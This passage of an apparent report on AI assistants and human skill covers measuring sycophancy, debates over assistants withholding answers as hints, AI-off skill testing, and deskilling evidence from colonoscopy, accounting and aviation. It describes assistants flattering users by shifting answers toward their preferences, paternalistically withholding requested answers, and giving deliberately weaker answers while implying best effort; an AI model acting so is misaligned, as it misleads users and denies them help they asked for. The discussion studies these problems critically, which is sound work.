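The two findings are compatible, because a flattering answer can still contain useful information. Suppose the true cost of a project is £100,000. A manager guesses £140,000. The model's own estimate is £105,000, but its flattering answer is £115,000. If the manager settles halfway between the guess and that answer, the new estimate is £127,500, which reduces the error from £40,000 to £27,500. An honest answer would have reduced it to £22,500. In this example, flattery reduces the benefit of using the AI but doesn't eliminate it.

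When a person asks about a quarrel with a colleague, there is no objectively correct answer to check the model's response against. If the model mostly repeats the person's own account, it adds confidence but very little information. Much professional work involves both objective questions and matters of judgment. For example, staff may ask in one message whether a contract contains a certain clause, which is objective, and whether the risk is worth taking, which is not.

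Even when people answer objective questions more accurately with a flattering model, the gain is only in how well they do with its help. To improve, they need to know when they are wrong, and a model that shifts its answers towards theirs makes their mistakes look smaller than they are.

Organisations can measure flattery in their own assistant with a simple test. They take 50 cases with two defensible options and submit each case twice in separate sessions, once with "I prefer A" and once with "I prefer B". If the assistant recommends A in 45 cases when the user prefers A and in 20 when the user prefers B, the stated preference has shifted its recommendations by 50 percentage points. If the preference had no effect, the gap would be near zero. Some gap is fine on questions of taste, where a person's preference is a good reason to recommend an option.

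### The dispute over paternalism

There is a good case for just answering. An adult who asks for a translation doesn't have to explain why they aren't learning Portuguese. The assistant also knows very little about the person's life, and can't easily tell whether they have stopped thinking or have more urgent work to do. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview. If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it their way.

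Withholding answers can also defeat its purpose. People disliked the most effective cognitive forcing designs, and someone who dislikes an assistant's hints can usually switch to another assistant in a few seconds.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that people's goals can conflict with what they want in the moment. Someone who has decided to learn Portuguese may still ask for a translation late at night. Giving it respects the request but works against the decision. The ratings in the disempowerment study fit this argument but don't prove it. People generally rated the riskier conversations higher, but they gave below-average ratings to conversations where they seemed to have acted on what Claude told them.

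Much of the disagreement is about whose goal the assistant is serving. If the person has asked for hints, an assistant that gives hints is following their instruction, and it's hard to call that paternalism. They may still have a good reason to change their mind, so they should be able to get the answer by asking a second time.

An employer's goal is different. A hospital can reasonably require its doctors to stay able to read a scan without AI, just as it can require them to attend training. It should tell them which requests the assistant will answer with only a hint, and why. Otherwise they may think the hint is the best it can do. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude never to give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that it is doing its best, and that seems right for any workplace assistant.

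An assistant's own guess about what would be good for someone is the weakest reason to withhold an answer. Suppose one request in ten comes from a person who would, on reflection, prefer a hint. If the assistant can't tell which one and gives everyone a hint, it goes against the wishes of nine people for every one it serves. The overall benefit could still be positive, since the nine may each lose only half a minute and the tenth may gain a lot, but the nine never agreed to lose time for the tenth person's benefit.

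Asking people each time what they want avoids guessing but adds a delay. At five seconds a request, 200 requests take about 17 minutes. A setting that people choose once for each subject takes almost no time and can record their goal before they are tempted to ignore it. People who never open the settings should get the answer, since the assistant has no evidence that they want anything else.

### Three people who ask for help

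The standard of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection sounds reasonable, but it gives clearer guidance in some cases than in others.

Suppose a student with an exam on Friday asks for the solution to a practice problem. The student wants the solution now but also wants to pass on Friday, when the AI won't be available. On reflection, almost any student would put the exam first, so the assistant should start with a hint and ask for an attempt. Experiments with AI tutors have tested whether hints protect learning. But a student with one evening left and six topics to cover might reasonably decide that reading worked solutions is the best use of the time. The assistant can mention that reading a solution feels more useful than it usually is, and then provide it. If the problem is homework that counts towards a grade, the school also has a say in how much help is acceptable.

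A lawyer with 20 minutes to file a document might ask which deadline rule applies. The lawyer would endorse getting the answer rather than a hint, with a link to the rule so that they can check it.

The lawyer might endorse each of 300 such requests and still be dismayed, a year later, to find that they can no longer work out a deadline alone. The assistant can't detect this by applying a standard to one request at a time. Someone has to ask the lawyer about the whole pattern at a quiet moment, and a monthly count of requests by type would be enough to start that conversation. If the firm has decided that its lawyers must stay fully able to work out deadlines themselves, it should schedule practice and let the assistant answer quickly when a deadline is close.

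The third person is deciding whether to leave a long marriage and asks the assistant what to do. The standard gives the least guidance here, because what the person would endorse on reflection depends on their values, and a long conversation with the assistant may change how they see those values. If an assistant flatters someone into certainty, they might sincerely endorse having relied on it. Similarly, the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who kept their false beliefs continued to approve of their conversations.

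It helps to ask whether the person would still endorse relying on the assistant if they knew exactly how it had influenced them. Askell and Carlsmith suggest a similar test for manipulation. It is a warning sign if Claude expects that a person would be upset to learn how it was trying to influence them. The test rules out flattery and one-sided selection of facts. It allows open argument, although the Anthropic trial of experts' judgment calls suggests that open argument can also change people's judgments a lot without their noticing how much.

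Refusing to give any opinion isn't a good answer either. Askell and Carlsmith count deliberately vague replies as a failure of honesty, and a person in distress may have nobody else to ask that night. The assistant can ask what the person is inclined to do and what worries them about it, supply facts about money and housing, and say plainly that it has heard only one side. If the person still wants its opinion, it can give one along with the best reason to disagree with it. If they want help telling their partner, it can comment on a message they have drafted, so the message stays in their own words.

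## Testing what people can do without the AI

People may be losing the ability to work without an AI assistant even when it behaves well. An AI-off test, a planned measurement of unassisted performance, checks for this directly. The test takes time and sometimes means withholding a useful tool, so managers may hope to rely instead on the results people already get with the AI.

### Why scores with the AI are a poor substitute

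In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five rules that determined the order of six objects. People first worked alone for about eight minutes. During the next 20 minutes, two-thirds of them could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object. Then everyone worked alone again. The main score was the number of objects placed correctly per minute.

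The researchers used scores from the middle phase to predict unassisted scores in the last one. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 objects a minute for the 49 people who had asked for AI, and too low by 0.15 for the other 75, some of whom had no AI to ask. These two results are one finding, because the errors balance out when a line is fitted to everyone's scores. By this estimate, among people with the same middle-phase score, those who had asked for AI did about 0.37 objects a minute worse in the last phase than the others, or roughly a tenth of the typical final score. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's assisted score wouldn't remove this gap.

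*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found that people who did better with an AI tended to do worse without it. Participants played the end of a game of Othello with help from a chatbot that knew the best move, then played two similar endings alone. Their score was the number of discs they held at the end, out of 64. Among the 97 people who finished every round, assisted and unassisted scores had a correlation of −0.307. Of the 29 who succeeded with the AI, 11 also succeeded alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who didn't succeed with it.

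How people used the chatbot may explain this. People who asked for the next move more often did better with the AI (a correlation of 0.375) and worse afterwards (−0.22). Those who explained their own thinking more often did no better with the AI but did better afterwards (0.36). One participant asked "where?!", followed by "now?" four times, and won the assisted game but averaged only 24 discs alone. Another asked about general principles, lost the assisted game with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result.

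The negative correlation is unlikely to hold in every job, because the researchers screened out skilled players, and in most occupations people who know the work well probably do better both with and without AI. The AI also didn't make people worse on average, since a comparison group who never had it scored about the same on the last two games. But the correlation shows that ranking employees by their assisted work can put the wrong people at the top. Employees' own impressions may not help either. After playing alone, people who had used the AI rated their success higher than the comparison group did, although they had done no better.

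Records of how people talk to the AI can't replace a test yet. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in people's rankings. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a May 2026 review, found no study of general-purpose assistants that linked, at any meaningful scale, people's usage records to how well they later performed without assistance.

### Separating starting skill from change

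A single unassisted score doesn't separate what someone could do at the start from what they have gained or lost since. Subtracting an earlier score helps, but both scores depend partly on luck. Someone who had an unusually bad first test will probably seem to improve on the second, even if their skill hasn't changed.

Wu and colleagues dealt with this by using a latent-ability model, in which ability is a hidden quantity that test scores measure imperfectly. Each person has a starting ability, θ₁, and their accuracy and speed in the first phase are two noisy readings of it. Their ability in the last phase is

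θ₃ = θ₁ + δ

where δ is the change in that person's ability. Accuracy and speed in the last phase are noisy readings of θ₃. The model finds the values of θ₁ and δ that are most plausible given all four readings, and uses the whole group's results to judge how noisy the readings are. If someone's first accuracy score was poor but their speed was good, the model puts their starting ability somewhere in between. It also gives a range for each person's change. Those ranges were wide, so an employer shouldn't judge anyone on two short tests.

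Almost everyone seemed to improve, and people who started lower improved more. People who spent more of the middle phase working before they asked for help also improved more, but how often they asked made no detectable difference. The evidence that working first helps is weak. The estimated effect was 0.125, with a plausible range from 0.002 to 0.246, and the range included zero once the model also accounted for the price of help. People also chose how long to try before asking, so those who tried longer may have been more motivated.

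The randomised comparison is less open to that objection, but its result was also uncertain. People with cheap access to AI improved by 1.32 objects a minute and people with no access by 1.95, a difference that could well be due to chance. Final accuracy was about the same in every group, but people with cheap access took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people with no access. Counting only correct answers would have missed this difference, so an AI-off test should also record time.

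### How to run an AI-off test

It is best to first test people before the AI arrives, because a team can't recreate that baseline later. Two rounds of testing are better than one, since the difference between them shows how much scores change through practice and luck alone. If the AI is already in use, the team can compare its staff with similar people who haven't used it. If no such people are available, it can use today's unassisted score as the baseline and detect further losses, but not earlier ones.

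Before anyone sees a result, the organisation should write down the minimum acceptable score and the retention margin, which is the largest fall in unassisted performance it will tolerate. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends something similar for people who review AI decisions. ICO's *Human review* lists what a test plan should contain, including the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

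The cases should cover the abilities that people need to keep, range from easy to hard, and have answers that experts have settled independently. A later round needs new cases of the same difficulty. Li and colleagues used game positions that shared a strategic idea but had different best first moves, so remembering the earlier answer didn't help. A workplace can split a pool of cases at random into two sets and give half the staff set A first and the other half set B first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for a change in skill.

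During the test, people should have everything they would have in an outage, such as reference books and colleagues, but no AI, not even the chatbots on their phones. They will know that the AI is off, but scorers needn't. Scorers also shouldn't know whose work they are scoring or whether it was done before or after the AI was introduced.

The timing of a test can change its result. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that people's accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over several weeks. Their accuracy before using the AI in each session did not detectably improve, but the study did not report the same decline there. Testing only at the end of a session might therefore pick up a temporary effect. It makes sense to test at the start of a working day and again some weeks later. The puzzle and Othello studies did all their testing in one session,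 so they can't show whether the differences lasted.

The test should also include some kinds of cases that people haven't handled with the AI. Someone may do well on familiar cases by remembering the AI's usual answers, then struggle when the situation changes. The team should report scores for familiar and unfamiliar cases separately, because an overall average could hide a sharp drop on the unfamiliar ones.

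### Five ways to test

| Method | What it measures best | Main cost | Main ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random AI-off cases | Individual tasks in real work | Slower or worse work on those cases | Some clients get less help |
| AI-off days | How a whole team copes | A day of slower work | Everyone served that day gets less help |
| Simulator or fixed case set | One person's skill on cases with known answers | Preparing cases and freeing staff | Little, since no client depends on the result |
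| Planted AI errors | Whether people notice wrong output | Preparing errors and stopping them in time | Deceiving staff, and possible harm if an error gets through |
| Accidental outages | How people respond without warning | Almost nothing beyond keeping records | Little, since nobody chose to withhold the AI |

Random AI-off cases are realistic, and they should resemble the cases done with AI because they are chosen by chance. But the difference in performance between the two shows what the AI adds today, not how much skill people have lost. If the supplier improves the AI, the difference grows even though nobody has got worse. To measure lost skill, the team has to compare its AI-off cases with the baseline.

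Withholding a useful tool can do harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with AI software and 36.7% without it. At those rates, in 825 examinations without the software, doctors would find adenomas in about 66 fewer patients. But Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference in a three-month trial and stopped using the software. Budzyń and colleagues considered it acceptable to switch the software off on some days because examinations with and without it were both routine care. That argument weakens if the software becomes standard and good evidence shows that it helps.

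AI-off days test things that single cases miss, such as whether colleagues still know whom to ask, but people can avoid the test by postponing work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten frequent chatbot users, six of them students, to manage without chatbots for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over, and others accepted lower standards in their writing. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. An employer can reduce this problem by choosing the days at random, announcing each one that morning and recording what people put off.

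A fixed set of cases is the most practical way to test one person, because everyone can face the same difficult cases and no client is at risk. If only one real case in 50 is dangerous, someone might wait months to see ten of them at work, but a test can present ten in an afternoon. The drawback is that people know they are being tested and probably look harder than usual, so a good score may overstate how well they do in everyday work.

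Planted errors test whether people notice when the AI is wrong, which the other methods mostly miss. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. Such errors are safest in a fixed case set. In live work, someone has to be ready to stop each error before it reaches a client. The organisation should tell staff in advance that it sometimes plants errors. This may make them more suspicious of correct output too, so the test should also count how often they reject good advice.

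Accidental outages give the most realistic evidence about sudden loss of the AI, but also the least controlled. A failure at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT along with many other services, so people lost more than their AI. Teams also postpone difficult work during an outage, so the cases they still handle are easier than usual. It is still worth having a short form ready to record what people did, what they delayed and what went wrong.

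For most organisations, a fixed set of cases with some planted errors is a sensible main test. If withholding the AI would do little harm, organisations can then turn it off for randomly chosen cases to check whether the results carry over to ordinary work.

### How many cases a test needs

Small tests easily miss real losses. Suppose a hospital wants to be able to detect a fall in unassisted detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, the rates in the colonoscopy study. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, counting apparent rises as well as falls (a "two-sided 5% level"). It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real ("80% power"). *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, a study protocol from Yemen, gives a standard formula for the number of cases in each period:

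*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.284, *p*₂ = 0.224 and *p* = 0.254, the top of the fraction is about 2.97 and the bottom is 0.0036, so the hospital needs about 825 cases in each period.

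| Fall to detect | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 28.4% to 25.4% | about 3,430 |
| 28.4% to 22.4% | about 825 |
| 28.4% to 14.2% | about 130 |
| 80% to 70% | about 294 |
| 80% to 60% | about 82 |

Detecting a fall in unaided performance that is half as large takes roughly four times as many test cases, so the organisation should decide how small a loss matters before it plans the test.

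The formula treats every case as independent, but cases handled by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of cases per doctor and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike one doctor's cases are. The Yemeni protocol assumed 16 nurses per hospital and an ICC of 0.05, which gave a design effect of 1.75 and raised the sample from 93 to 163 in each group. If 20 doctors each handled about 41 of the 825 cases and the ICC were also 0.05, the design effect would be 3 and the hospital would need about 2,475 cases. This is probably too pessimistic if the same doctors work in both periods, because each doctor's usual level largely cancels out. What remains is uncertainty about whether some doctors changed more than others, and including more doctors reduces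 that more effectively than collecting more cases from each.

To detect the same fall in one doctor, the hospital would need about 825 of that doctor's cases in each period. *Which is the better polyp detection metric* (MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a median of 90 examinations per doctor per year in a simulation based on a New Hampshire colonoscopy registry. At that pace, each period would last about nine years. A hospital can therefore use routine cases to test doctors as a group, but seldom to test them individually.

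A more informative score helps a little. MacKenzie and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 26% and 36% with 200 examinations in each period. The chance was 61% when they counted only whether the doctor found any adenoma, and 69% when they counted every adenoma. With 50 examinations, the figures were 20% and 23%. A test that small would usually find no significant fall even if the doctor had become much worse, so finding none would be poor evidence that the doctor had kept the skill.

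A fixed case set makes it more feasible to test one person, but only for large losses in accuracy. At two minutes a case, two rounds of 82 cases would take less than three hours each and could detect a fall from 80% to 60%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take nearly ten hours per round.

### What distorts the results

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out that people may do worse immediately after losing access to AI because they are less motivated or need to adjust, even if they have lost no skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with 354 people, the researchers removed an AI assistant without warning and then set three more fraction problems. People who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had it. The researchers treat skipping a problem as a measure of motivation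 independent of ability. That seems too strong, because people who find a problem harder also have more reason to skip it.

A tester can reduce the effect of surprise by warning people and letting them do a few unscored cases first. Recording skipped cases separately from wrong answers shows whether people stopped trying. Paying for good results may also help, and Wu and colleagues paid slightly more per point in their final phase. But if the purpose is to prepare for outages, the organisation also needs to measure the shock of losing the AI, so it should score the first few cases separately and keep them in the results.

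People get better at a test by repeating it, which can hide a loss of skill. In the puzzle study, people who never asked for AI raised their score by 90%, from 2.03 to 3.86 objects a minute, in about an hour. Experienced staff doing familiar work would surely gain much less, but even a small gain can mislead. If taking the test a second time normally adds five points, someone whose score stays at 80 may have lost five points of skill. The two baseline rounds give an estimate of the gain from practice, and a comparison group that doesn't use the AI gives a better one.

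Results can also change because the cases change. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If half the patients are older, the overall rate is 27.5%. If the share of older patients drops to 30%, the rate falls to 22.5%, although every doctor is as good as before. Reporting each age group separately or adjusting the rates statistically can correct for this. In MacKenzie and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 examinations per doctor, adjusting for patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination raised the correlation between measured rates and doctors' true ability from 0.89 to 0.95. With 50 examinations per doctor, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.63, because chance mattered far more than the mix of patients.

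Selective dropout may be the hardest distortion to correct, because the missing results are often the ones that matter most. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. Its 57 participants submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others refused to join, although METR thinks a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour contributed.

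In a test of skill, such choices would make people look more capable than they are. Suppose ten of a team's 20 members score 85% both before and after the AI arrives, while the other ten fall from 75% to 65%. The team's average drops from 80% to 75%. If six of the people who got worse skip the second test, the average of those who take it is 79.3%, almost the same as the team's original average. Comparing those 14 people with their own earlier scores shows a fall of 2.9 points, still well below the true five. The tester should therefore assign the cases, schedule the test in paid working time, and follow up with everyone who misses it. Any report of the results should include the number of people missing and their baseline scores.

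## Keeping experienced people in practice

Regular practice without the AI is the obvious way to keep experienced staff from getting worse. An AI-off test can reveal a decline, but not how to prevent it. How much practice people need depends on how quickly they lose ability while working with an AI, and the most direct evidence on that comes from colonoscopy.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists, the doctors who carry out colonoscopies, at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced the marking software in November and December 2021. Because the centres were in a randomised trial, the software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others.

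The researchers reviewed records of examinations done without the software in two periods of about three months each. Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, which gave the doctors time to get used to it.

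Detection rates fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors, although four doctors improved. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about results for individual doctors, because some had done very few examinations.

Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to find a growth. These doctors had also kept practising, since the software was off for 47% of the examinations in the second period. So the decline, if real, doesn't look much like ordinary deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such software become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy pictures when software was marking growths. That experiment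 measured people while the software was on, but a doctor used to waiting for marks might keep searching the same way when it is off.

### What else could have lowered the rate

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could have caused the fall. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software on.

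The later patients in the unassisted group were a little younger (median age 59, down from 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of them were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), and men have more adenomas than women. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases. If people from the waiting list were healthier in some way that nobody recorded, no adjustment could correct for it.

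Zhou points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later unassisted patients were randomly assigned to that group. It also has no figures for withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, so readers can't tell whether the doctors had started to hurry. Zhou adds that detection was low throughout, at 25.7% over the two periods, compared with the American target of 35%. The result may not apply to hospitals with higher initial detection rates.

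With the software switched on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients. That is lower than the 28.4% they had managed alone a few months earlier, although chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that unassisted doctors in earlier trials may also have got worse through using the software, which would make its benefit look larger than it is. But a change in patients would produce the same numbers. A separate trial found that this product raises detection by about a fifth. If so, 25.3% with the software corresponds to about 21% without it, which is close to the 22.4% the doctors found without it. We would expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but also if the doctors had become less careful both with and without the software.

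Two other criticisms seem weaker. The centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That can explain why the best centres fell most, but not why the combined rate fell, unless the whole first period was unusually good.

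*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports the objection that the study's secondary measures didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. But the average number of adenomas found per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20% drop was almost the same as the 21% drop in the main measure, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .071). The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. This is more reassuring, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half.

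In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the findings differently. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and redirect their attention, perhaps towards exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if an organisation fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. However, the Polish data don't show that the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

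### Studies that found no decline

At least two other studies have looked for a similar decline, and neither found one.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did better in the last phase than in the first, and three did worse.

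That is good evidence against a large lasting loss, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The range of plausible results for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which make up much of the extra that doctors find with such software. And these doctors found no more with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

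Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline might therefore be a temporary effect of switching back and forth that wears off after doctors stop using the software. If so, it would still matter to most organisations, because an outage affects people who were using the AI just before it.

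A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on that explanation. It used three years of records from a hospital that had installed the software in half its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 examinations with the software to 2,356 similar ones without it. The researchers kept a running total of results for each group to make gradual changes easier to see. Without the software, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate. Those who had started lower showed no significant change.

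This is closer to ordinary use than the Norwegian design, because the software remained available throughout. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and again no group went without the software entirely, so a small loss could be hidden by general improvement. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors. That is a mistake, since the Polish study had no inexperienced doctors.)

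A stable detection rate doesn't show whether doctors find the growths that matter most. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the examinations without the software. The letter suggests that the software draws attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. An undetected difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation, because invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook. Either way, an organisation that tracks only the overall detection rate could miss a change in what its staff notice.

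The largest recent study has the kind of comparison group that the others lack, but it examined how access to the software affects detection, rather than how it affects doctors' own skill. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 US veterans' facilities that received the software with 97 that had not yet received it. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the first group and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the second. They conclude that the effect on doctors' own skill "remains undetermined".

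After a few months of using such software, experienced doctors may find less without it, but the best-known evidence for this has a plausible alternative explanation, and two later studies didn't find a decline. None of the studies can rule out a loss of a few percentage points. A hospital therefore has good reason to test its own doctors, though not much reason to assume that they have already lost their skill.

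### The accountants whose software went away

People can lose much more when a system does the whole task for them. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT service firm whose managers decided to stop using a program for fixed-asset accounting, which means recording equipment, buildings and other lasting property and spreading their cost over the years of use. The program had seemed to work well, but the accountants had forgotten how to do routine tasks, and their daily work suffered once it was gone.

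The skills had been lost for some time, but nobody could see it while the software was running. The staff and the company eventually recovered through what Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call coping strategies. The same researchers later studied skill erosion at an accounting firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how growing reliance on automation made people less attentive to what the system was doing, to maintaining their own competence, and to checking the output. Neither workers nor managers necessarily noticed. When the software stopped, the company's accountants couldn't complete the task, which caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

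These are case studies without earlier test scores, so they can't show how much skill anyone lost or how quickly. They are also about conventional software replacing people's work. The accountants had apparently stopped doing the work at all, while the doctors in Poland still steered the camera, searched and decided every day. An organisation should therefore worry most about steps that its people no longer perform, even if the rest of the job keeps them busy. In a meeting, for example, staff may argue and decide as much as ever but never look up a source themselves, because the agent always does.

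### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than almost anyone else, and researchers have tested what they can still do without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying in routine and unusual situations, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

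The pilots' manual skills had mostly held up, even among those who said they rarely practised them. But some pilots struggled with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, deciding on the next navigational step, or recognising that an instrument had failed.

Attention seems to be part of the explanation. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these thinking tasks, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that automation itself makes mind-wandering more common. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping the thinking skills may depend on how actively pilots follow the automation. If that is right, pilots can get some practice on every flight without switching anything off, by working out the next step before looking at what the computer has chosen. A person working with an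 AI agent can do the same.

The study included only sixteen pilots, and nobody had tested them before they started flying automated aircraft, so the researchers inferred a decline from weak performance without observing one. The link with mind-wandering is a correlation. Pilots who found the tasks difficult might also have been less interested in following them.

Manual control can decay too. Haslbeck and Hoermann had airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator for *Flying the Needles* (2016), which Budzyń and colleagues cite in their reply about the colonoscopy study. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, though the groups may differ in more than practice. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since a pilot can satisfy an examiner and still fly less precisely than a colleague who lands several times a day.

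Regulators have responded with both rules and advice. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they fly or in a suitable simulator. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying, both in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. The European regulator issued similar advice the same year. In 2022 the FAA published longer guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, in which it asks airlines to set a policy on manual flying and train for it.

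The 2013 alert was based on an analysis of flights, incidents and accidents that had found more errors in manual handling. That gives reason to think there was a problem, but it doesn't establish that any particular amount of practice solves it, and the alert doesn't set a number of hours or flights. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Aviation's routine of practice and simulator checks is sensible and long established, but it is based more on accident investigation and professional judgment than on trials of different schedules.

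### How quickly skills fade

Research on skill decay, the loss of ability through lack of use, gives some guidance on scheduling practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 publications. Less than a day after training, people had lost almost no skill, but after more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average when freshly trained would then score below about 92% of freshly trained people.

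People also lost less skill on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on tasks judged by speed than on tasks judged by accuracy. This fits the pattern in Casner's pilots and suggests that a practice plan should favour diagnosis, planning and checking over the routine movements of a job.

How well people retain a skill also depends on how well they first learned it. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper found that overlearning improves retention, though the advantage shrinks with time. Staff who worked unaided for 20 years can probably go longer without practice than someone who learned the task six months before the AI arrived.

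These studies mostly looked at people who had stopped using a skill completely, often after a short training course. Someone who works with an AI every day still partly uses many of these skills, and may also be experienced. The figures are therefore a poor predictor of how much skill that person will lose, and are more useful for choosing which skills to check first.

At least one good test of different practice schedules comes from resuscitation training. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise chest compressions on a manikin every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellently, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the annual group. Resuscitation is a physical skill that most staff rarely use, so the monthly interval may not suit other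 skills. But the result is a warning against relying on an annual refresher course, which is often the easiest option to organise.

### Three ways to practise

Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Lenharo in 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Any practice plan is therefore partly a guess, and it helps to know which parts have some evidence behind them.

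| Method | What people practise | Feedback | Evidence that it preserves skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-off days | The whole job at its normal pace | Little, unless someone checks the work | Conflicting results from colonoscopy; advised in aviation |
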